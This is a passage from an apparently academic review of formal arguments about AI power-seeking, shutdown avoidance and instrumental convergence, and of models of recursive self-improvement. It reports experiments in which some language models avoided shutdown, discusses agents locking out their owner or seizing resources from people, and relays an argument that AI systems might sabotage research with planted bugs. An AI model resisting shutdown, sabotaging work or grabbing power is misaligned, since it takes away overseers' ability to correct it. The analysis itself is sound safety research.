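Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to training using Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. The parameter is the reward that developers attach to each kind of item, and the procedure is the training process, which produces a policy. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room, so no choice of rewards can direct it to anything outside. An algorithm that can explore a few more rooms will stay for the key in the first room if keys are worth more than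 swords, and leave to fetch a sword if the developers swap the two rewards. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far better, should be even easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. They call part of this argument speculative, in particular the idea that different rewards would give a trained system different internal goals.

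### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Turner (2022) wrote in the abstract of his thesis that most agent goals conflict with ours and that an agent would therefore "very probably resist correction". The theorems do not show that most goals conflict with ours, since the model contains no people.

Thorstad objects to this step because the argument for existential catastrophe needs agents that seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Shutdown avoidance only explains why people could not stop an agent that was already doing so. Turner and colleagues link shutdown avoidance to disempowerment by conjecturing that agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales or help people also does better with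 more of it. Citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering people might even close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

Turner and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorem can still cover conflict with people, provided that the modeller builds an environment where conflict is the way to keep options open. Suppose an owner will switch the robot off unless it first locks her out, so the window and the desk are available only if it does. The four assignments that favour the room now favour locking her out. The theorem does not establish how often the world has this structure, or whether the conflict would ever need to go further than locking someone out. Shutdown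 avoidance would matter even without a takeover, because many plans for handling a faulty system rely on switching it off.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's most original objection concerns the number of end states. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Nothing that happens there, such as the agent counting sheep, affects the outside world. Suppose Dreamland has ten end states and the room still has two. If all twelve rewards differ, the highest is in Dreamland in 10 of 12 cases. The same reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would choose to withdraw from the world.

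Defenders of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but then the danger has an easy remedy, since developers could build a Dreamland and tell their agents about it. They could instead reply that a clever agent would see that all the dreams are much the same and value them alike. But then they can no longer rely on counting states, because a single off state might equally well stand for many states that differ in ways the agent does not care about.

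The easy remedy is less convincing than the rest of the objection. Dreamland is harmless only because the model assumes it is. A real system that wanted to count sheep for ever would need electricity and repairs, as would the machine mentioned earlier that only wants to sit still, so it too might have a reason to interfere with the outside world. The remedy also works only on agents that care which dream they have. An agent that wants to make paint gets nothing from any dream, so for it the ten dreams are a single outcome. If the window and the desk differ in how much paint it can make there, the count goes back to one outcome in dreamland against two outside it.

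I think that last reply is right, but it concedes Thorstad's point. It relies on the claim that goals mostly concern the outside world, which is not part of the theorem.

### Which goals does training produce?

Counting rearrangements gives a probability only if the rearrangements are equally likely. They are equally likely to someone whose beliefs about the rewards treat every state alike, as with the independent uniform rewards above, but not to someone who knows that the developers rewarded the robot for obeying its off switch. If training gives nine robots in ten one of the two assignments that favour switching off, then nine in ten will switch themselves off, even though four of the six assignments favour the room.

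This is why Thorstad's objection that the model leaves out training matters. He illustrates it with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, which he values at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If he could also blackmail or murder her, 18 of the 24 ways to assign his four values to the four options would favour a crime. That makes him no more likely to commit one, because he acts on the values he has.

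Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They note that some entries in an orbit may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. A defender can also use the theorem to argue that anyone who expects trained agents to accept shutdown needs a reason to think that training favours goals that allow it, because the structure of the environment does not supply one. That is a fair demand, but developers who train their systems to comply have at least a partial answer.

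Turner later went further than this concession. In a warning at the top of his post *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, he writes that the post gives an unrealistic picture of reward. Real policies are not optimal, and a reward function is not the goal of the system it trains. It usually supplies the signal that adjusts the network during training, and a network adjusted in this way need not end up pursuing reward. He considers the paper with Tadepalli more realistic on this point, because its theorem covers the rewards that developers might feed into a training process. This avoids confusing rewards with goals, but developers do not choose rewards by shuffling them, so the theorem's count of rewards still cannot be read as a probability.

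### When people ask an agent to stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The shutdown problem is to design these agents so that they shut down when people ask, do not try to stop people from asking, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad argues that the existing theorems do not show that this is difficult.

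A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley concerns an agent that can make it more or less likely that someone presses its shutdown button. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are orderly in several ways and that it cares about tampering with the button only for the consequences. He proves that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to keep the button from being pressed. For example, if an agent expects a value of 10 if it stays on and 4 if it is shut down, cutting the chance of a press from 50 to 10 per cent raises its expected value from 7 to 9.4.

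Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can be evidence that the agent's plan is harmful. Suppose a plan is worth 1 if it is harmless and −100 if it is harmful, and the agent puts the chance of harm at 0.5 per cent. The expected value is about 0.5, so the agent goes ahead. If people would ask it to stop in 90 per cent of harmful cases and 1 per cent of harmless ones, a request raises its estimate of the chance of harm to about 31 per cent. The expected value drops to about −30, so the agent now prefers to be off. But this works only if avoiding the harm is part of the agent's own goal. An agent that values the plan at 1 either way would still go ahead. Thorstad accepts that defenders of the argument could assume agents with so little concern for people, but says they would have to argue for that assumption.

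The other theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, applies the swapping argument to goals learned in training. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced optimal behaviour in the situations it trained on. Thorstad rejects this assumption because systems generalise, and one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake.

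He also reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the models were instructed to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that the three models it tested stopped avoiding shutdown when told how to comply. These results show that some systems from 2025 resisted shutdown in at least one setting. They do not test the theorems, which are about many goals, and Thorstad points out that nothing harmful was at stake.

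If the problem is less severe than many suppose, some remedies may sacrifice too much performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, so the agents have no reason to prolong their runs. The theorem of Turner and colleagues does not cover such agents, because it applies to agents with reward functions, which rank every run against every other. However, agents trained this way also ignore good reasons to continue. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that picks the length at random collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown.

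### What counts as a state

Whether most goals favour keeping the robot's options open and avoiding shutdown depends on how the modeller describes its surroundings. The table applies when all the rewards differ and the robot values future rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

| End states outside the room | End states in the room | Share of arrangements that favour the room |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Window, desk | 67% |
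| Off | "In the room" | 50% |
| Off | Twenty places to stand | 95% |
| Ten dreams | Window, desk | 17% |

The first three rows can all describe the same building. A modeller who considers the exact spot in the room irrelevant will write down one state, while one who tracks it will write down twenty. This choice doesn't change the best policy for any single goal. If a robot is rewarded only for being in the room, for example, its best policy stays the same when the room is split into twenty states with equal rewards. The count changes because rearranging the rewards gives those twenty states different values, which creates goals that depend on the exact spot.

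Turner and colleagues' remarks about a vase show the same effect. They suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase in their path straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Suppose a robot can end up in the kitchen or the hall, with the vase intact or broken, and its owner rewards it equally for the two states in which it is in the kitchen, whatever the vase's condition. There are six ways to place two equal rewards on these four states, and only two of them ignore the vase. The other four reward an intact vase, a broken one, or some combination of place and damage. A theorem about most rearrangements of a goal that ignores the vase is therefore largely about goals that depend on the vase's condition.

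A modeller could try to prevent this by merging any states that no realistic goal would distinguish. A running system can probably affect far more of what goals are about than one that is off or asleep, so shutdown might well leave fewer distinct states to count than staying on. But the modeller would first have to decide which states realistic goals distinguish, and most of the argument would then rest on that judgement. Kovarik's attempt to define Extinction-level Goodhart's Law by counting rankings had the same problem, because the result depended on how many states the modeller had labelled as extinction.

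Whether most goals favour survival depends as much on what the rewards are attached to as on the choice of states. Turner and Tadepalli give an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player dies unless it climbs down a ladder. When rewards are attached to final outcomes, most ways of rearranging them favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. But if they are attached to the five possible first moves, four in five arrangements favour a different move, which kills the player. They consider agents rewarded for particular moves less worrying but also less useful, so their warning assumes that developers will mostly build agents rewarded for outcomes.

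## Does power-seeking still follow when less is assumed?

The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern agents that collect rewards in a Markov decision process, and the results depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Researchers have also looked for power-seeking in models that don't use this set-up and assume less about an agent's surroundings, its goals or both.

### Taking from a region the agent does not care about

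Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, respond to critics who expect a powerful AI system to leave people alone, for instance because it can find plenty of resources elsewhere. They model a universe divided into separate regions. At every step the agent acts in each region, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent knows exactly how the universe works and follows the plan that maximizes the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states.

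The agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's states equally. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that returns everything the agent puts in and also yields something new. The paper's example is solar panels, although the formal definition requires the return at every step, and building panels uses energy before they supply any. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region where people live, and a cheap lunch there would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without outside help. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then takes resources from the region where people live. The same is true if the agent cares slightly about that region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

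They illustrate this with the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1010 and want it to stay that way, while the only other region reads 0000. An agent that cares only about the other region can burn two of the bits there to flip the other two, which gives it two 1s. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it can flip all four bits in the other region and get four 1s. The people's pattern is also lost if the agent values a 1 in their region as much as a 1 elsewhere, because every optimal plan then flips or burns the two 0s in the people's region.

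The theorem is weaker than this example suggests. It shows only that the agent takes some resources, so an agent that picked one apple from an orchard would satisfy it. In the Bit Universe, the agent strips the region because another unit of energy is nearly always useful. The model also ignores limits on time and attention, since the agent can act everywhere at once and cares only about the final state. Hoarding resources would only delay an agent that wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible.

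This matters for the paper's argument about the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries on average about 100 million joules in living matter. They argue that richer supplies in the asteroid belt would not protect people, because the agent could take those and the Earth's resources too. It would trade with people only while trade brought in more than force. This is a good answer to critics whose only objection is that resources are abundant elsewhere, but the argument is weaker for an agent that is in a hurry or whose goal needs few resources. They also acknowledge that a real system might never find the optimal plan.

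### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks what a rational agent facing any given decision would do if we knew almost nothing about its desires. Like Thorstad, he separates what would be useful to an agent from what it would pursue.

In his model, an agent assigns a number to each world, a complete way things could turn out. We expect the same number for every world, and we think it as likely to be a given amount above that expectation as below it. We learn nothing about a world's number from the numbers of other worlds. A world includes the agent's own choices, so two different acts never lead to the same world.

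Gallow proves that such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, even if one is to seize a power station and the other is to water the garden. But biases appear when there are more than two plans, or when one choice leads to others.

One bias favours plans that leave less to chance. Suppose two plans each lead to a known world, while a third could lead to any of a million worlds with equal probability. The third plan's expected value is an average of a million independent numbers, so it will be close to the overall expectation. It is best only if both known worlds are worth less than that, which happens about one time in four. The other two plans are each best about 37.5 per cent of the time. Gallow proves that with three options, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being best.

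Another bias favours choices that lead to more choices. Suppose the agent sees a different prize on each of five days, can take only one, and must take the last if it has refused the others. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it waits on the first day four times in five. The last bias favours keeping the agent's present desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first. Keeping its desires allows two outcomes, and changing them allows only one. If the three outcomes are equally likely to be best, the agent keeps its desires two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the broader claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

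None of these biases favours survival. The result for two plans implies that the agent is as likely to play a single round of Russian roulette as to decline. If survivors may play again, each further round adds a plan that begins with playing, and the agent declines only if it prefers declining to all of these plans. More possible choices therefore make the agent more likely to risk its life.

Gallow also denies that the biases amount to seeking power over people. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to eliminate them would depend on how they responded, which leaves a lot to chance. An agent that wants to keep its desires from changing might see people as a threat, but they could also help it get what it wants. A choice can also be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. If asked for a number between one and a billion, he writes, he is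 more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

### Single plans and first steps

A reader of an online draft of Gallow's paper *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that the result for two plans answers the wrong question. Even if any particular plan that begins by improving the agent's technology is no likelier to be best than any particular plan that does not, nearly all the best plans could still begin that way. Gallow had already replied to an earlier version of this objection, saying that two biases work in opposite directions. An early step that opens up more choices is part of more plans, but those plans may leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias would be stronger.

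Whether power-seeking still follows depends heavily on the assumption that worlds have independent values, which other readers of the draft questioned. Suppose an agent starts at 0 on a line, has three moves and cares only about where it ends up. It can take three steps of length 1, each to the left or right, and finish at −3, −1, 1 or 3. Or it can spend its first move building a tool that lengthens each step to 10, and finish at −20, 0 or 20. If the seven positions have independent values drawn from the same distribution, the best one requires the tool 43 per cent of the time. If the agent instead wants to get as close as possible to a target chosen at random between −100 and 100, it should build the tool 89 per cent of the time.

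The target seems more like an ordinary goal, because it gives similar outcomes similar values. If values are independent, two worlds that differ by a grain of sand are no more alike in value than any other two, so hardly any agent in the model wants anything as simple as paint. The same assumption made Marklund and colleagues' requirement on proxies so demanding. Gallow assumes independence to avoid projecting human desires onto a machine, which is reasonable if we know nothing about the machine's goals. But the assumption also removes much of the advantage of general-purpose tools, so his result is weak evidence that agents with recognisable goals would not seek such tools.

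### A triangle of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) drops the independence assumption. It uses decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to one of at least three outcomes. Each plan gives every outcome a probability, and the full list of these probabilities is called a lottery. An agent has more power if it can achieve a larger set of lotteries. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are "randomly generated" in a weak sense: every way to rearrange them among the outcomes is equally likely, the distribution rules out no range of utilities, and there is no chance that the agent values all outcomes equally.

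Suppose a robot can leave the kitchen, the hall or the garden tidy at the end of the day. A lottery gives each of these three outcomes a probability, so every lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty of one outcome, and the centre represents equal chances of all three. A robot that can only pick an outcome at random, with equal chances, can reach only the centre.

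Now suppose the robot could raise the chance of a tidy kitchen to 1/2, lowering the other two outcomes to 1/4 each. Its lotteries would then form a line from the centre towards the kitchen corner. Proposition 1 implies that a random agent is more likely than not to choose a larger set of lotteries over a smaller set it contains. The robot benefits from the new ability if it values the kitchen above the average of the other two outcomes, and otherwise it is indifferent. If the utilities are independent and uniform, it benefits half the time, so with ties settled by a coin toss, it chooses the new ability three times in four.

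Proposition 2 covers a robot that could raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2. Its lotteries fill a small triangle around the centre, and every agent that prefers some outcome to another will choose this triangle over the centre alone. If the robot values the kitchen at 1 and the rest at 0, the ability raises its expected utility from 1/3 to 1/2. To gain the ability, it would accept a risk of up to one in three of a worthless outcome. Gallow had pointed out that power is bound to be useful if we define it as an ability to achieve one's ends with no drawbacks, but only in the way that free birthday candles are useful. Tarsney answers the charge that the propositions are trivial by pointing to the risks that agents would accept to gain power.

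Proposition 3 compares sets in different parts of the triangle. One set counts as more powerful if it contains the other after some outcomes have swapped names, much like the copies in Turner and colleagues' theorem. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not necessarily more likely. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives the three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones, so going down gives more power. But the extra lottery is useful only to agents that prefer the second outcome to the first, and they would have gone down anyway, so a random agent is equally likely to go up or down. A further proposition shows that a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set if that set surrounds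 the renamed one.

These results depend on how finely the modeller describes outcomes. Tarsney argues that survival usually gives an agent more power than destruction, because a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery as a destroyed one by doing nothing. In Gallow's model it cannot, because a world where the agent is destroyed is never the same as one where it sits idle. No set of lotteries on one branch can contain or surround a set on another, so Proposition 3 is the only one of these results that could still apply. Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival partly because they disagree about which outcomes to treat as the same.

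### Choices that power cannot rank

Tarsney then proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses two positions, a veto and a boost, that appeal to different kinds of agent. With three outcomes, the veto lets the agent rule out one and leaves the other two equally likely. The boost raises one outcome's chance to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each.

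| Utilities of the three outcomes | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1/3, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

An agent that is easy to please takes the veto because it wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please takes the boost because it wants the one good outcome. Tarsney's assumptions allow a population made up almost entirely of either kind. One natural measure of power is the highest probability that an agent can give to an event, averaged over all possible events (sets of outcomes). The veto scores 0.69 on this measure and the boost scores 0.65, but a population that is hard to please would still mostly take the boost.

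The gap matters in practice because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney accepts that agents will rarely if ever face a choice between two options where one set of lotteries contains the other. His first two propositions are therefore idealisations, like theorems about free information or infinitely repeated games.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The lotteries available to it would then fill the whole triangle, which contains every other set of lotteries, so no agent could do better with a different set. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

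Such an agent may also accept large risks. A robot at the centre of the triangle that values only the kitchen would accept up to a two-in-three chance of a worthless outcome to gain absolute power. If it could already secure a tidy kitchen 95 per cent of the time, it would accept at most a 5 per cent risk. Tarsney concludes that most agents would be tempted to seek power unless their prospects were already very good or the downsides of seeking it were very large. In a world with many powerful agents, where even the strongest cannot expect to come close to absolute power, instrumental convergence might be of relatively little use in predicting what they would do.

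In this argument, the prediction depends partly on capabilities and rivals, which researchers can investigate without knowing an agent's goals. But they still need to know something about those goals. As Gallow points out, a downside is something an agent does not want, so whether gaining power has only small downsides depends on the agent's desires as well as its abilities.

### Generality and prediction

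A result that assumes less might hold more widely but reveal less about any given agent. The table compares several results and examples on this point.

| Case | Assumed about goals | Assumed about the situation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares, cheap lunch | Little or no concern for the region, and a use for more resources | Separate regions that the agent understands fully | Certain to take something |
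| Gallow, any two plans | Random and independent | None, beyond different expected consequences | 50 per cent each |
| Gallow, five prizes | Random and independent, with the same distribution | One prize a day | 80 per cent wait |
| Tarsney, surrounded set | Any, except complete indifference | One set of lotteries surrounds the other | Certain to choose the larger set |
| Tarsney, veto or boost | Random in his weak sense | Neither set contains the other | None |
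| The same choice | Independent and uniform | Neither set contains the other | 67 per cent take the veto |

The surrounded-set result is an exception to the expected pattern, because it predicts behaviour with certainty while assuming almost nothing about goals. It does, however, require a very demanding assumption about the situation. Gallow proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. No theorem can therefore predict a choice between two such acts for every possible goal. To predict with certainty, a theorem has to restrict the goals, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares do, or compare whole sets of options, one of which is at least as good as the other whatever the agent's goals.

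So there is a trade-off, but it is among the range of goals, the range of situations and the strength of the prediction. Extra assumptions also make a prediction more precise without necessarily making it more accurate. The figures for building the tool on the line are both exact, but independent values gave 43 per cent and a random target gave 89 per cent. For a given agent, a single fact about its goals can matter more than any of the theorems. For example, its choice between veto and boost can be predicted from whether its middle outcome lies more than a third of the way up from its worst to its best.

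All three papers model the agent as a maximiser and accept that options which require no sacrifice can help agents with many different goals. Gallow and Tarsney both find some truth in instrumental convergence, but neither thinks it shows by itself that a catastrophe would happen. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also write that powerful AI systems are not necessarily dangerous. But they go further than Gallow and Tarsney by warning that a powerful maximiser whose goals miss part of what people value would, by default, neither cooperate with people nor ignore them.

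None of the papers shows that humans would lose power just because power is useful to an agent. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so willing to defer that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each friend has absolute power in his sense, and nobody loses any. He expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not give way, but leaves the conditions for that to future work.

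## What do simple models of feedback loops show?

The theorems about power take an agent's abilities as given. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe also include the claim that those abilities could grow very fast, because AI systems can help with AI research and better systems help more. Another feedback loop arises when a system changes the data it later learns from. Researchers have modelled both loops with equations simple enough to solve.

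### One exponent

Let A be the capability of AI systems, with today's level set to 1. The usual model of the research loop is

dA/dt = c·A^φ

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. The constant c sets the pace, and the exponent φ (unrelated to Kovarik's φ, which is an interpretation) determines how the speed depends on current capability. If φ is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If φ is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed, and the solution becomes infinite at a finite date. For any φ other than 1, the solution is A = (1 + (1 − φ)ct)^(1/(1 − φ)). The table uses c = 0.5 a year.

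| Years | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

Depending on the exponent, the improvement after ten years can be 32-fold or infinite. After one year, the highest and lowest figures differ by only about 5 per cent, so early measurements provide little evidence about which column matches the real world.

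Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The curve might fit until a factor missing from the equation becomes dominant. It could still be a good model if capability rose by several orders of magnitude before then.

Economists derive φ from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^s, where s is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ideas also become harder to find, so with the same staff, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−d). If the number of researchers is fixed, φ is 1 − d, which is below 1. But if AI systems do the research and A measures their efficiency, the same computers can run more researchers as A rises, and φ becomes 1 + s − d. This is 1.2 if s = 0.7 and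 d = 0.5, but 0.8 if s = 0.5 and d = 0.7. Ord points out that such a model describes a growing quantity of AI labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled growth in intelligence itself.

### Do ideas run out too quickly?

The singularity hypothesis holds that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpass people. Thorstad has argued in a separate paper that the hypothesis relies on growth assumptions with too little support, partly because good ideas become harder to find and one slow step can hold up the others. Economic evidence supports his point about ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms also put the exponent below 1 when they leave out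 AI's contribution to research.

These findings show that d is positive, but acceleration depends on whether d exceeds s. In the industries studied, a discovery did not automatically produce more researchers. In AI research it might, and then progress could accelerate even though every idea was harder to find than the last. Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that process's cost to zero would only halve the total, so efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call a limited gain like this a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit, which would also produce a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

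Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, describes a stricter limit. If each generation of AI improves by only half as much as the one before, a system that starts at 1 and first gains 0.5 will never exceed 2. The growth equation assumes away such a ceiling, because capability eventually passes every level for any value of φ, even a negative one. The philosopher David Chalmers's argument for superintelligence also relies on a strong assumption. As Yampolskiy (2017) notes in *The Singularity May Be Near*, it requires increases in intelligence to bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next system.

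### Improvements arrive in steps

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but designing and training a new system takes time. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. With φ = 1.2 and one improvement a year that adds 0.5 × A^1.2 to A, capability after ten years is about 370. This is far above its starting level, but capability remains finite in every year.

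Ord proves that capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if two conditions hold. The times taken by successive rounds of improvement must add up to a finite total, and capability must grow without limit as the rounds continue. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model meets both conditions. In it, AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the rounds instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total would be infinite, and capability could not become infinite by any fixed date, however large the gain per round.

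Generation times probably cannot shrink towards zero, since people or machines have to build chips and train models. Ord concludes that a strong loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches an infinite value. This is only partly reassuring, because capability can still grow very quickly. In the yearly version of the example, it rises from about 370 in year ten to about 2,900 in year twelve.

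### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could speed up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the equivalent of φ to exceed 1, which they test by multiplying three quantities:

- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms become more efficient relative to the growth of research effort
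- the effect of more efficient algorithms on AI capability
- the effect of AI capability on research effort

They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the score, so the acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by about 15 per cent (1/6.5).

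Evidence on the third quantity is very thin. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is well short of 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop does not currently sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

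That conclusion is fragile. The 9 per cent is an average, and if the whole gain came from the last eight points, the rate over those points would be about 19 per cent. The threshold is uncertain too. In one of the paper's estimates, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, and the engineers' reported gain would exceed it. But research effort may now be growing much faster, which would raise the threshold. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

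The AI companies' own figures show heavy use of AI in research. *RSI Is the New AGI* relays Anthropic's report that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and that in April 2026 the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI has published a chart of its median researcher's spending on coding agents, which Willison (2026) describes as rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August.

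All these figures are self-reported, and most measure activity, not progress. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as many discoveries, and spending on agents is an input to research. Self-reports may also be unreliable. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while an influential 2025 study found that AI made engineers less productive. Sienicki and Sienicki add that more AI involvement does not by itself show a sustained loop, in which each round's improvements increase the capacity for further improvement.

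A loop could also sustain itself in a narrow area. AI systems might become ever better at optimising code and passing benchmarks, where results are easy to check, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Better AI could also earn more money to buy computers, but they leave this loop out of their calibration because they expect it to be slower.

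### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

The growth equation holds c constant, which assumes that AI systems and people keep working on the next generation at every level of capability. In the Lawfare paper that disputes the classic account of self-improvement, the law professor Peter Salib argues that the usual reasons to fear a misaligned AI also give an AI reason to fear its own successor. An AI that builds a more capable successor cannot be sure that the successor will share its goals. If the goals differ, the successor may destroy the original AI or take its resources.

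Salib considers several ways around the problem. A paper-clip maker could give its successor a copy of its own objective, but if that objective counts only the clips each system makes itself, the two become rivals. Even with a single shared objective they might disagree, because training may have led the first AI to value bending metal into clips and the successor to value casting them. Exact copies of an AI would also compete if their goals refer to themselves. Faster hardware is safer for the AI, but it might require a chip factory, which people could notice.

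What happens then depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: to improve themselves, to recognise the risk of doing so, and to align a successor with their goals. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and alignment is the hardest. An AI that could improve itself would therefore refuse to until it had solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems can influence it. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) had already formally modelled an AI's reasons for restraint, but he assumed that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AI systems with specialised goals. Salib rejects that assumption, and he does not model his own argument mathematically.

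Salib's argument is weaker when people decide whether to keep improving AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recursive improvement can happen across a whole research organisation of people, AI agents and computers, without any one AI rewriting itself. An AI can do its assigned part of the work without choosing to build a successor. Salib accepts that people might push capabilities past human level themselves. He replies that AI systems with such fears might cooperate to sabotage the research, for instance by adding bugs to code, which would itself be a serious loss of control.

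Even an AI that recognises the danger of building a successor may decide to take the risk. Suppose it expects to achieve a value of 10 without a successor, 100 with a successor that shares its goals, and 0 with one that does not. It should build the successor if the chance of shared goals is above 10 per cent. If it expects people to replace it soon, and so to achieve a value of only 1 without a successor, a chance above 1 per cent is enough. Salib notes that companies tend to stop running obsolete models, which he treats as a reason for AI systems to hinder research. This practice could equally make them more willing to risk building a successor.

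A modeller can add such a motive by letting c change. With φ = 1.2, capability reaches 32 after five years. If all work then stops, capability stays at 32. If work instead slows so that c falls to a tenth of its earlier value, capability becomes infinite in year 55 instead of year 10. In that case, reluctance would cause a long delay without changing the kind of growth. People's decisions also affect c. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

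### When predictions change the data

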